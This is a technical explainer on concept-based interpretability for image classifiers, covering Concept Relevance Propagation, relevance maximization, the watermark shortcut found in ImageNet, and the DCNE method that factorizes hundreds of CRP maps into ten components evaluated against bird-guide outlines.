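The small network from the LRP section had two hidden neurons, h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = 2·x1 − 0.5·x2, and the output 2·h1 + h2. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the output was 7, and h1 received a relevance of 6 and h2 a relevance of 1. Blocking h2 leaves only h1's 6, of which the basic rule gives 2 to x1 and 4 to x2. Blocking h1 leaves only h2's 1, which the rule splits into 2 for x1 and −1 for x2.

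| Relevance that passes through | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| h2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| both (the LRP map) | 4 | 3 | 7 |

In the LRP map, x2 appears only as evidence for the class. The conditional maps show that x2 raised the score through h1 and lowered it through h2. If h1 detected redness and h2 detected round shapes, this pixel would raise the score through redness and lower it through roundness.

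The conditional maps of a layer add up to the LRP map under any of the rules, because each neuron divides its relevance in the same proportions, however much it receives. But the choice of rule affects whether the −1 is visible. Under z-plus, h2 passes nothing to x2, so the map for h2 is (1, 0) and the evidence against the class is lost. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, follow the CRP paper in using the flat rule for the pixels, z-plus for the convolutions and epsilon for the other layers. With this combination, a conditional map can contain negative scores only where the channel received negative relevance from the layers above.

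Users can set several conditions at once. Choosing the "fur" and "eye" channels in the same layer adds their maps together. Choosing "fur" in one layer and "stripes" in a lower one keeps only the relevance that passes through both.

Concepts can also be ranked by their totals, but not by their brightness in a heatmap, which shows how concentrated the relevance is. In a photograph of a dog, the LRP map was brightest around the eye, although the "fur" channel contributed more to the "dog" score than the "eye" channel did. The eye channel's relevance fell on far fewer pixels. If an eye channel spread a relevance of 2 evenly over 20 pixels and a fur channel spread 6 over 600, each eye pixel would score 0.1 and each fur pixel 0.01.

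For the Northern Flicker, Achtibat and colleagues examined the five most relevant channels in one layer of a ResNet-34. Two channels, which they named "red spot" and "black eyes", marked the head. Two "dots" channels marked the torso, and a channel for elongated dots and stripes marked the wings. The dotted texture contributed most to this prediction, but a reader could not have guessed that from a heatmap, because it is brightest on the head.

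Ordinary LRP computes every channel's relevance in a single pass, so a program can rank the channels first and make conditional maps only for the top few. On one graphics card, this took less than a second per photograph for a VGG-16, and making all 512 maps of one layer took 8 seconds. Preparing the reference images from 50,000 photographs took about 50 minutes, but this has to be done only once per network. Computing the maps takes little time, so the number of maps is mainly a problem for the reader.

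### Choosing reference images

A conditional map shows where a channel mattered but not what it detected there. The usual remedy is a form of activation maximization that selects the photographs that activate the channel most. Achtibat and colleagues propose relevance maximization (RelMax), which selects the photographs in which the channel was most relevant to a class. Both methods run the whole dataset through the network, give each photograph one score per channel, and keep the top few for each channel, often eight. The score is either the sum of the channel's values over all positions or the largest single value.

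Activation maximization and RelMax can select different photographs because a strongly activated channel may have no effect on later layers. Suppose the only neuron that uses channels 1 and 2 computes ReLU(2·a1 − 3·a2), where a1 and a2 are the channels' activations. In one photograph, a1 is 5 and a2 is 4, so the neuron computes ReLU(10 − 12) = 0, and channel 1 has no relevance. In another photograph, a1 is 2 and a2 is 0, so the neuron's activation is 4, all of it due to channel 1. Activation maximization would choose the first photograph for channel 1, and RelMax would choose the second.

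Activation and relevance can differ in real networks. For one strongly active neuron in a ResNet, their correlation across images was 0.547. Across the neurons of one channel, the correlation between average activation and average relevance was only 0.111.

For example, channel 350 in the twelfth of VGG-16's 13 convolution layers is activated most by photographs of brightly coloured cars, along with bananas and artichokes. But it is most relevant to three classes, alligators, limousines and crocodiles, in mostly grey pictures. The channel detects a coarse pattern that bananas and artichokes share with reptile scales, and the network mainly uses it for reptiles. In the top RelMax photograph, an alligator, it was the second most relevant channel in the layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. In the photograph that activated it most, an ambulance, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%.

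The filter weights support RelMax in a simpler case, where two first-layer channels of a bird classifier both respond most strongly to green. RelMax showed yellow birds for one of them. That channel's filter has a large positive weight for green and a strong negative weight for blue, so it also responds to yellow. The other channel's filter suppresses red, so yellow barely activates it.

RelMax also depends less than activation maximization on whether one takes the sum or the largest value. For one VGG-16 channel, both versions of RelMax and the largest-value version of activation maximization selected bow ties and neckties. The sum version of activation maximization selected round, orange objects instead, because a sum favours patterns that cover much of the picture and a tie is small. For a channel that responds to underwater scenes, the largest-value version of activation maximization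 wrongly selected the legs of long-haired dogs.

This stability doesn't prove that RelMax shows the right concept, and Achtibat and colleagues concede that a clear quantitative comparison is difficult because the images have to convey a meaning. RelMax also depends on the choice of LRP rules, so a different rule could select different photographs. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both the RelMax images and those chosen by activation maximization. Activation maximization shows how a channel might react to an unusual picture, which could matter if someone used the network on new kinds of images.

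Even well-chosen photographs can mislead, because people notice the most striking thing in them. The researchers admit that a bright red dot on a bird's head distracted them in one set, when the channel was responding to the stripes on the bird's breast. They now crop each photograph to the area that can influence the neuron with the highest value. They find this area by running a backward pass from that neuron with the flat rule, which gives some relevance to every pixel connected to it. They then make a conditional map of the crop, smooth it, and black out the parts of the crop where the map is below 40% of its maximum.

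The dataset also affects how clearly the reference images show what a channel detects. In a collection that contains only birds, all the reference images for a channel may show the same species and so share the same colour, beak and markings. Adding photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection, made it clear that one of the flicker's channels detects dots about three pixels wide.

Users can also ask for reference images for one class at a time, even without labels, because relevance always refers to a chosen output. The classes that benefited most from one VGG-16 channel were "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". Their images showed red berries, red stripes and red combs, so the channel's concept was red.

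### Starting at the output or at the channel

The backward pass can also start at a channel instead of the class score. The channel's activations then serve as the starting relevance, and the map shows which pixels activated the channel, whatever the class. Achtibat and colleagues use this kind of map to black out parts of the reference images. When the pass starts at the class score, the map instead shows where the network used the channel for that class.

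For a single neuron under the basic rule, the two maps differ only by a factor. Starting at h1's activation of 3 gives the inputs relevances of 1 and 2, while starting at the output gives them 2 and 4. But a channel has many positions, and the layers above may weight them differently. Suppose a channel has an activation of 3 at two positions, and the class score multiplies the first by 2 and the second by −1. Both positions have a relevance of 3 if we start at the channel, but 6 and −3 if we start at the output, because the same feature counts for the class at the first position and against it at the second.

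*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) applies this distinction to networks that take DNA sequences as input instead of images. It uses activations to identify which units detect something informative and CRP relevance to identify which of them the network uses. Its simulation has 32 units in four groups of eight, and each unit detects one short DNA pattern. The first group detects informative patterns and affects the output. The second also detects informative patterns but doesn't affect the output. The third group, the shortcuts, affects the output although its patterns carry no information about the right answer. The fourth detects uninformative patterns and doesn't affect the output.

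The eight units with the most CRP relevance included only about half of the informative units that the network used. The rest of the eight were shortcuts. These did contribute to the output, so an explanation of the network should include them. But their conditional maps were as clean as those of the informative units, so a clear, recognisable concept with high relevance may still be something the network should not have learned.

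### Concept atlases and composition graphs

A concept atlas combines many conditional maps in one picture. A program divides the photograph into superpixels, which are small regions of similar pixels. In each region, it adds up each channel's relevance and ranks the channels. It fills the region with the top channel's colour and adds dots in another colour for the second-ranked channel.

In the flicker's atlas, "red spot" and "black eyes" are the most relevant concepts on the head, and the "dots" channels are the most relevant on most of the upper body. "Red spot" is also the second most relevant concept in part of the tail, where the bird has a narrow red stripe that is easy to overlook.

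A per-pixel atlas shows smaller features but gets noisy when many channels are involved. To keep the background from filling up with colour, Achtibat and colleagues leave out regions whose average relevance per pixel is less than a tenth of the highest. They use the average because a total would depend on the region's size.

The atlas is easier to read than a stack of maps, but it shows only the channels' ranks, so a region where the top two channels hold 21% and 20% of the relevance looks the same as one where they hold 80% and 5%. The atlas may also leave out many channels. When a VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a man standing in water "swimming trunks", the five most relevant channels responded to the man's upper body, skin and hair and to the water. The researchers consider this a sign of unreliability because none of the five directly concerned the trunks, but a channel for trunks could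 have ranked sixth.

One way to check a region of the map is to list the channels with the most relevance there. In a picture labelled "tabby cat", the LRP map put a little relevance on some flowers at the bottom, which none of the leading channels explained. The top channels in that region were one whose reference images showed flowerpots, with 6.1% of the region's relevance, and one for pasture, with 5.4%. The plants had therefore contributed slightly to the "cat" score.

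Composition graphs show how a concept in one layer depends on concepts in the layer below. To build one, the program blocks all but one channel, passes relevance down a single layer and adds up what each lower channel receives. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, Achtibat and colleagues traced an "animal on branch" channel in the last convolution layer of VGG-16. Its relevance came from channels for horizontal wood, brown knobbly textures, colourful feathers and colourful threads. The graph describes only one prediction, so the same channel could depend on fur in another photograph.

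Tracing relevance down another layer requires extra backward passes. Suppose the top channel sends 4 units of relevance to channel A and 2 to channel B, and channel C, one layer further down, receives 3. All 3 could have come from A, or 1 from A and 2 from B. A single pass gives only the total, so the program has to repeat the pass with relevance flowing only through A and then only through B. If the graph follows the three strongest channels at every step, two levels take 1 + 3 = 4 passes and three levels take 1 + 3 + 9 = 13. The number of concepts the reader has to interpret grows just as fast.

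### Relevance along paths

Following the strongest channel at each step can miss the strongest combination of channels. Suppose channel A has a relevance of 10, split equally among five lower channels, while channel B has a relevance of 6, of which 5 goes to a single lower channel. A search from the top would choose A and then one of its lower channels, a pair with a relevance of 2, even though B and its lower channel form a pair with a relevance of 5. Xiong and colleagues therefore call CRP's layer-by-layer search greedy and propose scoring combinations of channels directly.

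Their framework, the normalized relevance measure, starts from paths that go through one neuron in each layer. The small network has four paths from an input to the output, with relevances of 2, 4, 2 and −1. Dividing each by the output, 7, gives 2/7, 4/7, 2/7 and −1/7, which sum to 1. These normalized relevances can be added like probabilities, except that some may be negative.

An LRP score is the sum over all paths that start at a pixel, which for x1 is 2/7 + 2/7 = 4/7. The relevance that RelMax maximizes is the sum over all paths through a channel, and a CRP score is the sum over the paths that start at the pixel and pass through the channel. Summing over the paths that pass through two channels in different layers gives their joint relevance, which a program can calculate without listing every path.

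To test the scores, Xiong and colleagues measured how much of a class score depends on two channels working together. They compared the full score with the score after removing the first channel, the second, and both:

joint contribution = full − without first − without second + without both

If the score falls from 10 to 4 when either channel is removed, and is still 4 when both are removed, the joint contribution is 10 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 6, because the whole effect requires both channels. If the score falls to 7 without the first channel, 8 without the second and 5 without both, the joint contribution is 10 − 7 − 8 + 5 = 0, and the channels act independently.

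Over 100 ImageNet photographs and two late layers of VGG-16, joint relevance had a correlation of 0.53 with this measure. The next best method, which removes both channels at once and records the drop in the score, had a correlation of 0.04. This is a weak comparison, since none of the alternatives is designed to separate joint effects from individual ones. When the researchers grouped image positions with similar activations instead of using channels, joint relevance had a correlation of 0.40, against 0.34 for the next best method. Even a correlation of 0.53 leaves most of the variation unexplained. But removing channels does not rely on LRP, so the test is some evidence that relevance traces real connections between layers.

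The normalization matters less than its name suggests, because it corrects a growth in relevance that doesn't occur with rules that conserve the total. The experiment that demonstrates its value used the alpha-beta rule with α = 1.5 and β = 0, which increases the total at every layer. The network read 100 time steps, of which only the 80th determined the answer, and without normalization the relevance of the early steps grew enormously.

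Scoring pairs of channels also makes explanations more complex. Two layers of 512 channels each form 262,144 pairs, so a reader can look at only a tiny fraction of them.

### The watermark on the safe

Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to find an error in ImageNet. For a photograph of a safe, the LRP heatmap of a VGG-16 with BatchNorm highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a faint watermark. The heatmap alone could not show whether the network had reacted to the watermark or to the door of the safe behind it.

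For each channel in the tenth convolution layer, they added up the relevance within the band. Channels 203, 361, 483, 454, 414 and 486 had the highest totals. Activation maximization suggested that these channels detect white strokes. It selected images of spider webs and whiskers for channel 361, for example. The RelMax images mostly showed white lettering, which meant that the network was using the strokes to read watermarks.

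To find out how much the watermark mattered, the researchers set the activations of the 20 channels with the most relevance in the band to zero, one after another. After each step, they recorded the network's confidence in its four most likely classes. The channels helped the network recognise the safe, but it could still do so without them, which means it must have used other features as well. This test gives stronger evidence than the maps because it measures what the network does when the channels are missing. However, it covers only one photograph, and some of the remaining channels may also have responded to the watermark.

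A reverse search, for classes in which channel 361 had high relevance, found whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers as well as safes. Many of the photographs had similar watermarks, and conditional maps for channel 361 confirmed that its relevance came from the letters. The network had learned to use one accidental feature for several unrelated classes. People checking the dataset could easily have missed the lettering because it is thin, pale and sometimes hard to see.

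Channel 361 also had high relevance for pumas and spider webs, where it detected the animal's whiskers and the threads of the web. Those are legitimate features, so deleting the channel might make the network worse at recognising both classes. The researchers therefore suggest a correction that applies only to the affected classes. The class-by-class RelMax search revealed this risk, whereas a search over all classes at once might have shown only the lettering.

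### Channels that are not single concepts

Achtibat and colleagues give four reasons why some CRP explanations are hard to read:

- Several channels may represent nearly the same thing.
- A concept may be abstract, poorly defined or a mixture of unrelated things.
- The reference images may be poor, for example because they are too alike.
- The conditional map may not make clear which feature of the object the channel responded to.

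Their explanation for a photograph of a koala has more than one of these problems. Four of the five most relevant channels marked the face, and three of those could have been responding to the fur, the eye or both. The fifth seemed to detect a tapered shape, but its connection to a koala was unclear. For a grey catbird, the reference images came from a collection of bird images, so it was hard to tell whether two of the channels detected particular kinds of head. For a hedge maze, four of the top five channels detected stripes or parallel lines, and the fourth of these added little to the first.

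CRP treats each channel as one concept, which the researchers describe as a simplification. Their own examples contradict it, since channel 350 responds to both cars and coarse patterns, and the watermark involved at least six channels. The calculation doesn't depend on this assumption, because a user can open any group of channels together and still get a correct share of the LRP map. The assumption matters when someone names a channel. The researchers acknowledge that names such as "red spot" are their own reading of a few pictures.

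The conditional maps also depend on how the network splits its computation among hidden neurons. Suppose the small network instead had the hidden neurons k1 = x1 and k2 = x2, and the output 4·k1 + 1.5·k2. It would compute the same function, and the basic rule would still give the inputs 4 and 3. But the conditional maps would be (4, 0) and (0, 3) instead of (2, 4) and (2, −1), so neither would show evidence against the class. This dependence is reasonable if the aim is to describe one particular network, but it means that "x2 counts against the class through h2" describes the network's internal structure, not the function it computes.

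Merging channels that seem to show the same concept might shorten an explanation. Achtibat and colleagues tested this on a group of channels in the last convolution layer of VGG-16. To find channels that behave alike, they measured the cosine similarity of activation maps on the photographs that best represent each channel, then averaged the results. One group responded to keyboard keys, round buttons and dials, and even roof shingles seen at an angle. Its members looked largely redundant when compared by activation.

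They then made conditional maps for four of these channels. All four were active on the buttons of a remote control and the keys of a laptop, but their relevance differed greatly.

| Channel | What its reference images show | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | round buttons | positive | negative |
| 357 | keyboard layouts | negative | positive |
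| 446 | round and angular keys | none | none or slightly negative |

Channel 446 was highly relevant for a different class, "typewriter keyboard". The network used small differences between these channels to tell similar objects apart. Merging these channels into a single "button" concept would let the support from channels 7 and 94 cancel the opposition from channel 357, just as the LRP map of the small network hid the −1. Channels are therefore safe to merge only if they have similar relevance as well as similar activations.

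## Reducing hundreds of concept maps to ten

The ResNet-34 that Kondapaneni and colleagues trained to recognise birds has 33 convolution layers on its main path, with 7,616 channels in total. Three more convolutions in the skip connections add 896. CRP can make a map for each channel, so a single photograph yields roughly 8,000 maps. Their method, Discovering Conceptual Network Explanations (DCNE), replaces these with ten.

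The aim is to replace the full set of maps, E, with a much smaller set, E_s, whose quality Q(E_s) is close to Q(E). Kondapaneni and colleagues measure quality as overlap with features from a birding guide, and how they compute that overlap affects how much quality appears to be lost in the reduction.

### From 300 maps to ten components

DCNE makes the ten maps in five steps:

1. Rank the channels of all layers by their total relevance, averaged over the photographs of one species, and keep the top 300.
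2. Use CRP to make a conditional map of the photograph for each of these channels.
3. Write each map as one row of a table. A photograph of 448 by 448 pixels gives 200,704 columns.
4. Factorize the table by NMF with ten components.
5. Turn the ten components back into images.

NMF approximates the table M by the product of two smaller tables:

M ≈ W · H

H has ten rows, one map for each component. W has 300 rows, one for each channel, and each row lists how much of each component is in that channel's map. Neither table may contain a negative number. The program starts from a guess and adjusts both tables for up to 200 rounds to bring their product closer to M.

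Here is a small example with four channels and four regions of a bird:

| Channel | Crown | Face | Wing | Belly | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A head component (2, 1, 0, 0) and a body component (0, 0, 1, 1) together reproduce the whole table. Channel A is three times the head component, B is twice the head component, C is twice the body component, and D is the sum of the two. A reader with time for only two maps who picked the channels with the most relevance would see A and B, which both mark only the head, while the two components also cover the body.

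DCNE keeps the component maps, H, and drops the weights, W. In the example, the weights show that the head component accounts for 18 of the 24 units of relevance and the body component for 6. This split can't be recovered from the brightness of the maps, because doubling a component and halving its weights leaves the product unchanged. The ten maps also leave out evidence against the class, because no component can be negative.

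A more serious loss is that NMF can merge channels that detect different things, because it groups them by where their relevance falls. Channels A and B mark the same regions in the same proportions, so they end up in one component. If A detected the red of a stripe and B detected its shape, the component map would show only that something about the stripe mattered, as the LRP map did. CRP split the LRP map by channel to separate such features, and NMF can recombine them.

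Users can still trace a component back to the original channels. Kondapaneni and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between each component and each of the 300 original maps. The similarity is 0 if two maps have no marked pixel in common. The head component has similarities of 1, 1, 0 and 0.85 to channels A, B, C and D, and the body component has 0, 0, 1 and 0.53. A user could then look at the reference images for A and B to find out whether the head component stands for a colour, a shape or both, but would have to look at more than ten pictures in total.

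### Grouping components across photographs

Kondapaneni and colleagues use these similarities to compare components from different photographs. The 300 channels are the same for every photograph of a species. If channels A and B respond to the head, a head component will resemble their maps whichever way the bird faces. The 300 similarities therefore describe a component regardless of its position, whereas matching pixel by pixel would fail if one bird faced left and the other right. Sixty photographs with ten components each give 600 sets of 300 similarities.

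They also considered two simpler methods. Clustering the photographs by each channel's relevance would group whole photographs rather than features. Clustering the raw maps would separate a white wing stripe on a left-facing bird from the same stripe on a right-facing one.

DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups the 600 descriptions. It forms a cluster where enough points lie close together and discards isolated points as outliers. The paper's main text gives a maximum of seven clusters per species, but its appendix gives four to ten. For each cluster, the reader sees the five examples closest to its centre.

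In each species, one or two clusters matched the features from the guide well, including the white wing stripes of the Bohemian waxwing, the yellow belly of the cedar waxwing and the black head stripes of the white-throated sparrow. The unmatched clusters included one on branches for the cedar waxwing and one on the white-throated sparrow's wings, although the guide mentions two white wingbars there. Other clusters remained hard to interpret. A match with the guide is weaker evidence than a match with an outline, because the researchers consulted the guide after seeing the clusters, and a page about a bird describes most of its body.

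### The bird-feature dataset

The photographs come from CUB-200-2011, which covers 200 bird species. Its labels mark parts such as the beak and describe their appearance, but they are not enough to tell very similar species apart. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore took their features from All About Birds, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's online guide.

| Species | Features from the guide |
|---|---|
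| Bohemian waxwing | red undertail feathers, white wing stripe, grey belly |
| Cedar waxwing | white undertail, yellow belly |
| Song sparrow | reddish-brown striped head, stripes that meet on the chest, whitish moustache stripe |
| White-crowned sparrow | black striped head, brown striped head (juvenile), orange-pink bill, peaked head shape |
| White-throated sparrow | black striped head, brown striped head (juvenile), white throat patch, yellow eye spot |

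They paid one annotator a flat fee of $125 to outline these features in 60 photographs of each species. The annotator skipped any feature that was not clearly visible, and the researchers reviewed every photograph and asked for corrections. They tested no attribution method until the outlines were final, so they could not have adjusted the outlines to suit DCNE. Because only one person drew the outlines, nobody knows how much two annotators would have disagreed about a feature as vague as a "peaked head shape".

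The network correctly identified 81.8% of the test photographs across all 200 species. Among the five species in the study, its accuracy ranged from 77.3% for the song sparrow to 100% for the cedar waxwing and the white-crowned sparrow.

The quality score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the map and the outline divided by the number in at least one. Because a map has no sharp edge, the program first applies a threshold and counts only the pixels above it. If 80 pixels exceed the threshold, the outline contains 100, and 60 are in both, the IoU is 60 / (80 + 100 − 60) = 0.5.

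For a photograph x and a feature f with the outline V_f, the score of an explanation is

Q_f = max IoU(a > t, V_f), over all maps a in E(x)

where t is the threshold. Only the map that fits best counts, however many others there are. Kondapaneni and colleagues then average this score over the photographs.

### DCNE against CRP and the CAM methods

The comparison includes two versions of CRP. CRP-300 uses the maps of the 300 most relevant channels unchanged, and CRP-10 uses only the top ten. Grad-CAM and its relatives normally produce one map, which would have put them at a great disadvantage, so Kondapaneni and colleagues made a map for every convolution layer and treated these maps as comparable to a set of 50. They stored map values as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and chose a threshold for each method and species using photographs set aside for this.

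| Explanation | Maps per photograph | Thresholds chosen for the five species |
|---|---|---|
| CRP-300 | 300 | 25 to 100 |
| CRP-10 | 10 | 0 to 100 |
| DCNE | 10 | 25 to 50 |
| Grad-CAM | one per convolution layer | 100 to 200 |
| LayerCAM | one per convolution layer | 50 to 150 |
| XGrad-CAM | one per convolution layer | not reported |
| FullGrad | one per layer | 150 to 200 |

CRP-300 had the highest average overlap, followed by DCNE. CRP-10 did much worse in all five species. The paper charts the averages without listing the numbers, and therefore doesn't give the exact size of the "slight reduction" from CRP-300 to DCNE. The chart's scale ends at 0.30, so even CRP-300 matched the outlines only loosely.

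The ranking of the methods varied by feature. A CAM method beat CRP-300 on the song sparrow's moustache stripe, the white-throated sparrow's throat patch and the cedar waxwing's white undertail. All the methods scored low on the undertail, and Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that the network does not detect it.

DCNE beat CRP-300 on the cedar waxwing's yellow belly and on the brown head stripes of young white-crowned sparrows. It can do this because its ten components are new maps, not a selection from the 300. If one channel marks the left half of the belly and another the right half, each has an IoU of at most 0.5 with the whole belly, but a component that combines them can reach 1.

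Splitting or combining features can also lower the score. DCNE put the two white stripes on the Bohemian waxwing's wing in separate maps. The stripes are one feature in the guide, so if they are equally large, a perfect map of either has an IoU of only 0.5. For the white-crowned sparrow, one cluster joined the orange bill to the black head stripes. If the bill covered 20 pixels and the stripes 80, a map of exactly those 100 pixels would score 0.2 for the bill and 0.8 for the stripes. These scores are below 1 because the network, or the factorization, divides the bird differently from the guide, not because any pixel is wrong.

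### Why the top ten channels repeat one another

CRP-10 and DCNE both show ten maps, but they differ in which ten they show. Kondapaneni and colleagues found that the most relevant channels tend to mark the same feature, and their maps often spread over the whole bird, while DCNE's components mark different places. However, some of DCNE's maps have the flaw of putting strong relevance on the background.

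The ranking probably adds to the repetition. Under LRP rules that conserve the total, every layer divides up the same class score, so a feature that passes through several layers can appear in the ranking once for each layer. Channels in narrow layers also tend to rank higher, because the average channel holds 1/64 of the total in a layer of 64 channels but only 1/512 in a layer of 512. ResNet-34's narrow layers come early, where channels respond to edges and colours that occur all over a bird. Skip connections make these shares inexact, but a bias toward early layers would explain why the top maps were so broad.

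Ranked lists of concepts are repetitive in other kinds of network too. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) describes images with words from a large vocabulary and sorts those words into 120 clusters of synonyms and related terms. The 25 strongest concepts for a class came from a median of 16 clusters. Without a module that calibrates each concept's contribution, the median fell to nine.

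Another way to avoid repetition is to choose concepts more carefully instead of merging them. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this for networks that first predict human-named concepts and then use them to predict the class. It picks concepts one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value of

relevance to the class − average redundancy with the concepts already chosen

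Relevance and redundancy are both measured as mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Suppose concept A has a relevance of 0.9, B has 0.85 and C has 0.4. The procedure picks A first, then subtracts each remaining concept's redundancy with A from its relevance. If B's redundancy is 0.8 and C's is 0.1, B scores 0.05 and C scores 0.3, so C is next. Applied to CRP, such a rule would keep every map tied to a single channel, which makes it easier to find out what the map represents, but it could not combine two maps that each show half of a belly.

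Both approaches depend on how one defines redundancy. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) represents what each neuron responds to as a vector, measures how similar each neuron is to its closest match, and averages the results. It warns that neurons with similar meanings may still do different jobs. For example, the stripes of a zebra and a striped boarfish are alike, but a network that has to recognise both animals may need to represent their stripes separately. DCNE compares positions in one photograph, but two channels that mark the same position may respond to quite different things.

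### How the number of maps affects the score

Kondapaneni and colleagues say that more maps would most likely improve the score, and they are not surprised that CRP-300 came first. A simple model shows how large the effect can be. If each map's overlap with an outline were a random number between 0 and 0.5, the expected best of n maps would be

0.5 · n / (n + 1)

The expected best score is 0.25 for one map, 0.455 for ten and 0.498 for 300. CRP-300 would therefore beat any ten maps by about 0.04 on average without being a better explanation in any other way. The formula assumes that the maps are independent. If the ten maps were three distinct maps and copies of them, the expected best score would be 0.375. Such duplication is one reason for CRP-10's low score.

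In practice most maps probably miss a given outline, and then the number of maps matters far more. If each map had a 2% chance of fitting the outline, a set of ten would include a good fit 18% of the time, and a set of 300 would 99.8% of the time. Ten arbitrary maps would then do much worse than 300, so DCNE's near tie would be a considerable achievement. The advantage of a large set could therefore be small or very large, depending on how the overlaps are distributed.

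In one experiment that avoids the problem, Kondapaneni and colleagues always scored ten components but varied the number of CRP maps that went into the factorization from 10 to 300. Overlap improved for all five species as the number of maps grew. Since the program always had only ten components to choose from, extra chances cannot explain the gain. The components were better because they drew on more channels. The experiment stopped at 300 maps, so using more maps might have improved the score further.

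DCNE also scored higher than the CAM methods, even though those methods had more maps. Resolution may be part of the reason, since a CAM map cannot trace something as small as a yellow eye spot when each cell in the layer corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

The best-match score makes large sets of maps look more useful to a reader than they are. The program finds the best of 300 maps by comparing each with the expert's outline. A reader who wants to know what the network used has no outline and would have to search all 300 without knowing which one to look for.

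Object detection researchers met the same difficulty a decade earlier. Some detectors first propose boxes that might contain an object, and one way to judge the proposals is to average the overlap between each real object and its best box. *Object-Proposal Evaluation Protocol is 'Gameable'* (2015) lists this score, called "average best overlap", among the standard ones. *How good are detection proposals, really?* (2014) points out that more boxes give a better chance of success, so it compares methods at similar numbers of boxes. In the bird study, only the comparison between DCNE and CRP-10 meets that condition.

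Average best overlap also lets one box count for several objects. *What makes for effective detection proposals?* (2015) avoids this by pairing each box with at most one object. Pairing each map with at most one concept would matter for the white-crowned sparrow, whose striped head and peaked head shape occupy nearly the same place. Suppose one map has an IoU of 0.6 with the stripes and 0.5 with the head shape, and no other map exceeds 0.1 for either. The best-match average is 0.55. If each map can count only once, the average falls to at most 0.35, because a second map has to be matched to the head shape.

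### Why more than 25 components did worse

The score fell when Kondapaneni and colleagues raised the number of components beyond about 25, even though adding a map to an existing set can never worsen the best match. This can happen because NMF recomputes all the components when their number changes, so the map that best fitted an outline may disappear.

The decline probably happens because features break into pieces. Suppose the outline of a yellow belly contains 100 pixels and one of ten components covers 80 of them and nothing else, giving an IoU of 0.8. With many more components, NMF might split the same area into four patches of 20 pixels, which together fit the original maps more closely. The best IoU is then 0.2, even though the patches still cover the same 80 pixels.

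With 300 components, NMF could in principle return the 300 original maps and match the score of CRP-300. But many other factorizations would reproduce the table equally well, and the procedure doesn't favour the one with the original maps. The limit of 200 rounds may also have stopped some of the larger factorizations, which went up to 250 components, before they finished.

Like the lead of CRP-300, the improvement up to 25 components may come partly from having more maps from which to pick the best. In the model with random overlaps between 0 and 0.5, going from three maps to 25 raises the expected best overlap from 0.375 to 0.481. Overlap peaks at 25 because beyond that number the extra chances and better separation no longer make up for fragmentation, so the peak doesn't show how many concepts the network uses. Kondapaneni and colleagues chose ten components with human memory in mind,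 accepting some loss of overlap.

### Overlap and faithfulness

Kondapaneni and colleagues do not report two measurements that would test the faithfulness of the ten maps, which overlap does not measure. The first is the share of the original maps' relevance that the components reproduce. The second is how far the class score falls after switching off the channels most similar to a component, as the CRP researchers did with the watermark channels.

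For three species, Grad-CAM's best threshold was 200 out of 255, which leaves only the brightest core of each map, but a person looking at the heatmap also sees the wide blur around that core. The thresholds also come from photographs with expert outlines, which a user who wants to explain a different classifier usually won't have.

DCNE saves the reader time but adds computation. The program still has to make the 300 CRP maps, and factorizing them then takes about 45 seconds per photograph on a desktop processor. The study covers only one ResNet-34 and five of its 200 species, so it is unclear how far the result generalizes. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest testing transformers and other datasets. They also suggest established tests with people, since nobody in the study used the explanations for a task.

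### Work since 2024

DCNE appeared as a poster at a workshop of the 2024 ICLR machine-learning conference. Kondapaneni and colleagues released 24 GB of explanations and other data with it, and according to their project page, they have since added ten more classes to the bird dataset.

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) avoids the separate clustering step by running NMF on up to 60 images at once. It filters the activations by attribution before factorizing them and reduces the result to six concepts. Because the images share one factorization, each concept is the same in all of them.

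*NeurFlow* (2025) groups neurons by the visual features they respond to rather than by position in a photograph. Because some channels respond to more than one thing, a neuron can have several sets of features, and two neurons are grouped if any of their sets match. Xiong and colleagues make one map for a whole group of neurons spread over five layers of VGG-16. They compare adding up the neurons' relevance with counting only the relevance that passes through the group in every layer.

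*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025), by three of the four DCNE researchers, compares two networks instead of explaining one. It again extracts ten concepts, this time from activations. The researchers now justify ten as a balance between reconstruction error and the amount of computation, and they don't mention human memory. They tried 5 to 20 concepts. Larger numbers reproduced the activations more accurately but produced disproportionately many concepts that the other network seemed to lack.

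For their main comparison, they also replaced best matches with a regression model that predicts each concept of one network from all the activations of the other, so that several channels together can stand for one concept. If one network's concept combines a dog's ears and snout and the other network has a separate concept for each, the best match is poor even though both networks detect both features. This is the same problem as the waxwing's two wing stripes. In most cases, the regression gave a higher similarity than the best match did.

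The new study also checks the networks' behaviour, which DCNE did not. The researchers replaced a concept's values in one network with values predicted from the other and recorded the change in output. Poorer predictions changed the output more when the concept was important, but made no difference to the class scores when it was unimportant.

In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) later questioned whether a few NMF concepts with typical examples are enough to understand a network. They trained a small network on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s and compared an early version (94% accurate) with the final one (98% accurate). With three concepts each, the NMF explanations of the two versions looked the same. Such explanations usually illustrate a concept with the images in which it is strongest, and here those were easy digits that both versions handled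 well. The differences lay in weaker, noisier concept values for digits that the early version was unsure about. DCNE could hide differences in the same way, because it shows only the five examples nearest the centre of each cluster.

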